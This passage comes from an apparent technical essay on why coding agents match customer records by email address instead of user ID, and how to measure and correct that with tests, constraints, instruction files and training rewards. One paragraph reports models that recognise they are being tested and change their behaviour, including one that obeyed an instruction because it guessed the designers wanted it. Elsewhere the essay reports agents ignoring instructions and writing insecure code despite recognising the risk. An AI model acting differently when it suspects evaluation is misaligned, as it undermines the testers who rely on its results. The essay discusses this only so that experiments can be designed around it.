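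The table assumes that an agent's errors on one version of a task are unrelated to its errors on the other. That is unlikely. A confusing task would raise both error rates, which makes the gap more stable. A task with a prominent email column would raise one and lower the other, which makes the gap less stable. Resampling whole tasks, a form of bootstrap, accounts for both effects:

1. Keep all the runs of a task together, including both versions.
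2. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the gap and the criterion from the runs of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of resampling. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), keeping related comparisons together widened the intervals by 11 to 27%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used a formula instead of resampling and found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another.

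About 50 tasks is a sensible minimum, because *GYROval* gives that as the usual threshold below which such methods tend to produce intervals that are too narrow. Turning down the model's randomness setting isn't a good substitute for more tasks, because Miller warns that this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

### Three controls

Human programmers should do the same tasks, with the same files, documentation and visible tests. If their gap is also about 20 points, agents don't favor readable fields more than people do, which would fit the idea that models learned the habit from human code. If the human gap is 5 points, something else must be adding to the agents' preference. Each person should see only one version of a task, because the first version would reveal what the second is testing. They would also have to work without a coding agent, or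 the experiment would compare agents with agents. Results from the same person are also related, so this part needs dozens of programmers, not just dozens of tasks.

A separate question can show whether a mistake comes from missing knowledge. The experimenters would ask it in a new session, because it could prompt the agent to check during the task. They would show the agent the same records and ask whether one customer can have different email addresses in the two systems. They should ask the same about customer numbers, so that the questions don't favor either field. If an agent answers correctly but still matches by email, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it, like Qwen3 Coder Next with the duplicate reservations.

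The experiment should also test several models at different levels of reasoning effort. If an agent spends the extra effort checking the sample messages, its sensitivity might rise without a change in its criterion. It would then make fewer mistakes but still lean toward email addresses when the evidence was weak.

Results can change between generations of models. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the same prompts with newer Claude models and found that the agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool in 21.4% of answers with Fable 5, up from 11% with Sonnet 4.5. A finding about keys could become outdated just as quickly. Each coding agent also combines a model with other software, so a difference between two agents may not come from their models.

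### How the test could mislead

The prompt's wording may hint at which field to use. "Match messages by customer" resembles the column name customer_number, and "find each sender's orders" may suggest the email address. Experimenters should test several wordings and check that the gap is similar across them. Other column names in the database can also be hints, as they probably were for GPT-4o-mini in the masking experiment.

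The framework in which the agent works may also influence the result. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application in two frameworks, using prompts that described the features but left many security decisions open. Both agents passed 92 to 96% of the tests of stated requirements in one framework and 73 to 75% in the other. The researchers attribute about half of that difference to protections that the first framework supplies automatically. Similarly, a framework whose login system looks users up by email could produce a preference for emails over opaque IDs that has little to do with the model. Running the test in at least two frameworks would help reveal this.

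In some tasks, the email address is a defensible choice even though the experimenters consider the customer number correct. For example, a shop may let people buy without an account, so some orders have no customer number. Matching by email once and then storing the number can also be a sound design. A consistent choice can also be neither right nor wrong. In the same security study, Claude Code always protected passwords with a method called bcrypt and Codex never did, but both agents' methods were acceptable. Before any agent runs, several experienced database designers should independently name the correct key for each task, without knowing what the experiment is about. The experimenters should then drop the tasks on which the designers disagree.

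Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested, because two customers named Ana Costa in a sample of ten look like a trap. It might then follow the textbook advice to use IDs, which would reduce its errors in the number-correct version and increase them in the email-correct version. The test would therefore understate a preference for readable fields, or even show the opposite one.

*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that gave instructions to simulated robots, offers some evidence of how often this happens. On dangerous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models voiced suspicion of a test in 19% of the tasks that required one response and 6% of those in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. But suspicion didn't always make models more careful. In one run, a model guessed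 that the test's designers wanted it to carry out the instruction, and did so.

Placing the revealing customers among several hundred ordinary ones would make the records look less like a test. The experimenters could also compare the gap in runs where the agent voices suspicion of a test with the gap in runs where it doesn't, though some models rarely show their reasoning. They could also examine account lookups in software that agents have already written for real users, since those agents weren't being tested. Those projects have no matched version in which the email address is correct, so the experimenters couldn't tell a preference from ordinary mistakes.

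## How to correct the choice

A team can prevent wrong matches without first finding out why its agents make them. It can write a rule that agents must match records by ID, pass the ID to every service, add database constraints, and test with customer records that are easy to mismatch. Only the companies that train the models can change their tendency to favor readable fields.

### A written identity rule

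Coding agents usually load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, when they start work on a project. A team could add this rule to it:

> Use `user_id` to decide which account a record belongs to, never a name or email address. Send `user_id` with every request to another service, and read it back from the reply. If a record arrives without a `user_id`, hold it for a person to review.

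The first sentence follows Google's advice to developers who use its sign-in service, and that advice agrees with the OpenID Connect rule against identifying users by email address. The second covers the step missing from MenuGen. The third keeps the agent from falling back on whatever field is available.

The rule works only if the agent follows it. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against the changes that agents later made. Compliance averaged 59.8%, but agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The typical instruction applied to only three changes, so many of these results rest on very few observations. The checks were automatic, and only 67 of the 94 that the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. Compliance averaged 63.6% for instructions about implementation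 details and 38.2% for those about architecture, and an identity rule could belong to either group.

The layout of a configuration file may have little effect on whether an agent follows the instructions in it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with a certain comment. Across 1,650 sessions, compliance didn't detectably depend on the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files or a contradictory instruction elsewhere. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. The decline wasn't steady, but if it had been, an agent that complied 90% of the time at first would comply about 83% of the time ten functions later. An agent told to use user IDs could therefore do so in its first lookup and use an email address in a later one.

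Studies of whole instruction files are less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that agents followed the instructions well, but that the files raised costs by over 20% and didn't generally help agents solve more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs. Both studies scored the finished code with tests, and ordinary tests wouldn't detect a switch from email addresses to user IDs, so their results are weak evidence against an identity rule. Gloaguen et al. recommend limiting these files to requirements the project's README doesn't already cover, and three sentences about keys fit that advice.

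### Where agents notice instructions

Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* describes about a dozen experiments from early 2026 on how to get agents to use its payment service correctly. The results depended heavily on where Stripe put the guidance.

| Where Stripe put the guidance | Result |
|---|---|
| Files and comments inside its software packages | Agents almost never read them |
| A warning in the reply to a request | Agents took the data they needed and ignored the warning |
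| An error in reply to a request that used an outdated version | Agents identified the problem and corrected the request |
| A set of instructions split into parts that agents load as needed | About 10% better on Stripe's tests than one large file |
| An installation command for those instructions, on the login page | 30–35% of the people who saw it copied it |

Stripe doesn't report the number of runs or the models it used, so its figures are only a rough guide. Its result for split files is compatible with McMillan's, because the extra files in McMillan's experiment mostly gave the agent more to read, while Stripe's split let agents skip the parts they didn't need.

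These results suggest putting the identity rule in the file that the agent loads at the start, rather than in a comment beside the users table or in the login package's documentation. Errors may work even better than a written rule. A team could make the account lookup accept only a user ID and write a separate function for login. Code that tried to match a payment by email would then fail as soon as the agent ran it.

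Some evidence supports enforcing rules this way. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned projects' written instructions into automatic checks that alerted the agent to violations. Over 300 tasks, compliance reached 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written instructions. A similar check for the identity rule could flag any search by email outside the code for login and password resets. It might still miss code that loads every account and compares the email addresses one by one.

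### Carrying the ID through every service

A rule to match by ID can't help if the ID isn't available where the match happens, so the remedy is to supply it. With Stripe, the application can send the user ID in the client_reference_id field.

This even works with payment links, which are fixed web addresses that open a payment page without a request from the shop's server. The shop can add the ID to the address, and Stripe includes it in the message that reports the completed payment. Customers can see and edit the address, so the shop shouldn't treat the ID as proof of who is paying.

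The ID must also exist before the payment starts. Stripe's *Reading the signals* describes shops whose web page creates the order only after the bank has authorized the payment. If the customer closes the page before the order is created, the shop holds money without a corresponding order. The article suggests creating a pending order first, then putting its ID in the payment's metadata. It also recommends an automatic check, on every new version of the software, that each held payment has an order ID. This check catches a missing ID, but not code that includes the ID and still matches by email.

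Old records and outside services may still lack the ID, so some systems need a fallback. DX, whose software reports on how developers use tools such as Claude Code, documents this order for matching new data to a user:

1. Look for a user whose stored ID matches the account ID or user ID in the new data.
2. If there is none, look for a user with the same email address, but accept the match only if at least one side has no ID.
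3. Otherwise, create a new user.

The condition in step 2 prevents a matching email address from overriding a mismatch between IDs. It would also have protected accounts at the 52 websites that let in the new owner of an old email address. It doesn't help when the stored record has no ID, because the new owner of the address would inherit the record. In that case, a shop should ask the user to confirm an email match before it stores the ID.

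DX then links these users to its own user profiles by email address alone. All records with the same address go to one profile, even if their IDs differ. Anyone who uses a personal address for Claude Code has to be linked by hand, so Ben's activity would be missing from his profile until somebody noticed. That may be tolerable in a usage report, but a shop that used the same method would lose his credits.

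When an agent looks up customers itself, the lookup can list every match or check the customer's street on the server. Both changes reduced actions on the wrong customer in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A program can also replace long IDs with short numbers that are easier to copy.

### What database constraints catch

Constraints apply to everything that writes to the database, including code that an agent writes for one task and then discards. A shop could define its tables like this:

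```sql
CREATE TABLE users (
  id    bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  email text NOT NULL UNIQUE
);

CREATE TABLE purchases (
  session_id text PRIMARY KEY,
  user_id    bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES users (id)
);
```

UNIQUE applies to the email address, and REFERENCES makes user_id a foreign key to the users table.

| Mistake | Unique email address | Foreign key |
|---|---|---|
| A second account for ana@example.com | Caught | Missed |
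| A purchase for user 9999, who doesn't exist | Missed | Caught |
| A second account for Ben, under okafor@work.example | Missed | Missed |
| A purchase by Ana Costa, user 5821, stored under the other Ana, user 5822 | Missed | Missed |

The uniqueness rule fails for Ben because it only compares addresses. His two differ, so the database accepts both, and nothing in the table shows that they belong to one person. The foreign key fails for the Anas because it only checks that an account exists, not that it is the right one.

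The other constraints help a little. If a search by email finds no account for Ben's payment, NOT NULL prevents the code from storing a purchase without a user. Ben still has no credits, but the developers get an error message. The primary key on session_id stops the shop from recording the same purchase twice when Stripe repeats its message.

Models don't reliably add their own checks when a database lacks constraints. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for a university database that declared no constraints. The data was supposed to obey six rules. For example, two people couldn't have the same email address, even if one was in the student table and the other in the instructor table. In 60 trials that didn't mention the rules, the models never wrote a check.

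When the prompt listed the rules, 55 of 60 answers included a check, but 40 of those skipped the change without raising an error if the check failed. Such checks can also let duplicates through when two programs run at once, because both may find an address free and then insert it. Only one answer used PostgreSQL's general protection against this problem. Kalumin and Deshpande found these faults by reading the SQL and did not run it.

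The 60 unchecked answers show the risk of leaving constraints out, but not that models write bad SQL, because a model can reasonably leave such checks to a database that enforces them. A uniqueness rule on email addresses covers only one table, so a shop that keeps customers and staff in separate tables would need extra code to stop a customer and an employee from sharing an address, or a single table for all login addresses.

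### Four tests for a payment system

Tests can catch the two mistakes that both constraints miss.

| Test | What happens | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Second address | Ben, user 5823, signs in with ben@example.com and pays with okafor@work.example | User 5823 gets the credits, and no new account appears |
| Shared name | Ana Costa, user 5822, buys credits | User 5822 gets the credits, and user 5821's balance doesn't change |
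| Another user's address | Ben types ana@example.com on the payment page | User 5823 gets the credits, and user 5821's balance doesn't change |
| Missing ID | A payment from ana@example.com arrives without a user ID | Nobody gets credits until a person has reviewed it |

Code that matches by email passes the second test, because the two Anas have different addresses, but it fails the other three. Each test has to check the balances in the shop's own database, not just the payment in Stripe.

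A person should supply these customers, because an agent that assumes each customer has one address will probably write test data with the same assumption. Agents can also misjudge their own tests. In Liang and Ho's benchmark, some agents took an error about a nonexistent customer as a sign of success.

The strongest evidence that ordinary tests aren't enough comes from security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 186 tasks from features that human programmers had once implemented with a security flaw. The best agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code also passed the security tests for only 11.8% of them. Nearly four in five of its working solutions had a flaw that the ordinary tests missed. Telling the agent the type of weakness in advance raised the 11.8% only to 15.1%. The ordinary tests had the same gap as a payment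 test without Ben, although the model is old and the flaws weren't about keys.

### Rewards that depend on the right match

Companies that train models could put the same customers into their training tasks and give a reward only if the credits reach the right account. Ordinary data would do this only occasionally. Suppose that 2% of customers pay with a second address and that each task tests 20 purchases. The chance that a task includes no such customer is

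0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Code that matches by email would then earn the full reward in about two thirds of the tasks. Including one deliberate mismatch in every task would prevent this. The training should also include tasks where the email address is the right key. Otherwise, a model could learn to pick any column whose name ends in "id".

None of these studies trained a model this way, so they provide no direct evidence that it would work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call for more rigorous training but don't test any. The closest attempt may be the text-to-SQL project that corrected its reference queries, including one that grouped movies by title. The project corrected many kinds of fault, so a higher score wouldn't show whether the choice of key had improved.

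There is indirect evidence that training has to target the problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved many more of the 186 tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, only 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of the older model's. Better general coding ability evidently didn't improve security. Targeted training can also have drawbacks. Training on placeholder names, for example, made models worse at summarizing ordinary code.

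### Prompts and security checks in vibe-coded applications

Someone with little programming experience probably wouldn't know to write an identity rule or a foreign key. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied software whose makers mostly describe what they want and leave the code to an agent. They collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They then audited 200 that were live on the web and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the audited applications.

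Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to eight failure modes, none of which is matching people by the wrong field. The nearest is "hidden security rules", which accounts for 55.5% of the vulnerabilities and covers requirements the user never stated, such as checking on the server whether someone may see a record. In an example from another category, a login page found the account by email and let the person in without a password, because the agent had left the password check for later. Looking up an account by email is normal at login, so the fault was the missing password check.

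The audit looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A mismatch that makes a customer lose credits wouldn't count as one, so the audit doesn't show that wrong matches are rare.

The researchers also tested what reduces such mistakes. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the mistake and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each case three times under eight setups. The table shows how often the vulnerability came back.

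| Setup | All 70 cases | Hidden security rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra with a short prompt | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same, asked for code that is ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Same, with added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Same, asked for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Same, asked to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Same, with a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% |
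| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the failure rate, and so did the hardened setup with added security instructions. Using a stronger model made almost no difference. In about a fifth of the failed runs, the agent recognized the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, so a reminder alone may not be enough.

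The detailed prompt made things worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the technical details literally and used its own judgment less. An identity rule is also a technical detail, so a rule that named the wrong field could do more harm than no rule. None of the 70 cases tested the choice of key, so the same prompts might have a larger or smaller effect on that choice.

### Correcting too far

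An agent that has learned to avoid email addresses may avoid them where they belong, such as in a login form. It may also put opaque IDs on pages that people read, such as a refund page where a clerk needs to see the customer's name.

Surrogate keys can also allow duplicate accounts for the same person. If a form creates Ben's account twice, the database can give him the IDs 5823 and 5824, and both rows are valid. The table needs a second uniqueness rule on a value from outside the database, such as the login service's name combined with its permanent ID for the user.

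Even that rule can't prevent every duplicate. Suppose Ben signs in through Google, forgets, and returns months later through Facebook. The two services give him different IDs, so the shop creates a second account and his credits seem to have disappeared. Matching by email would have found the first account, but with the usual risk that the address now belongs to someone else. It is safer to link the accounts only after Ben has signed in both ways.

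Requiring unique email addresses can also be too strict. Members of a family may share one, and DX deliberately allows the same address under several accounts. A shop that drops the uniqueness rule needs another way to find duplicates.

Holding payments for review can delay legitimate ones. Stricter instructions caused a similar problem in the retail experiment, where they stopped two models from completating almost all ordinary tasks. A team that adopts the sample rule should count how many payments are held. A high number would probably mean that the user ID is getting lost on its way to the payment company.
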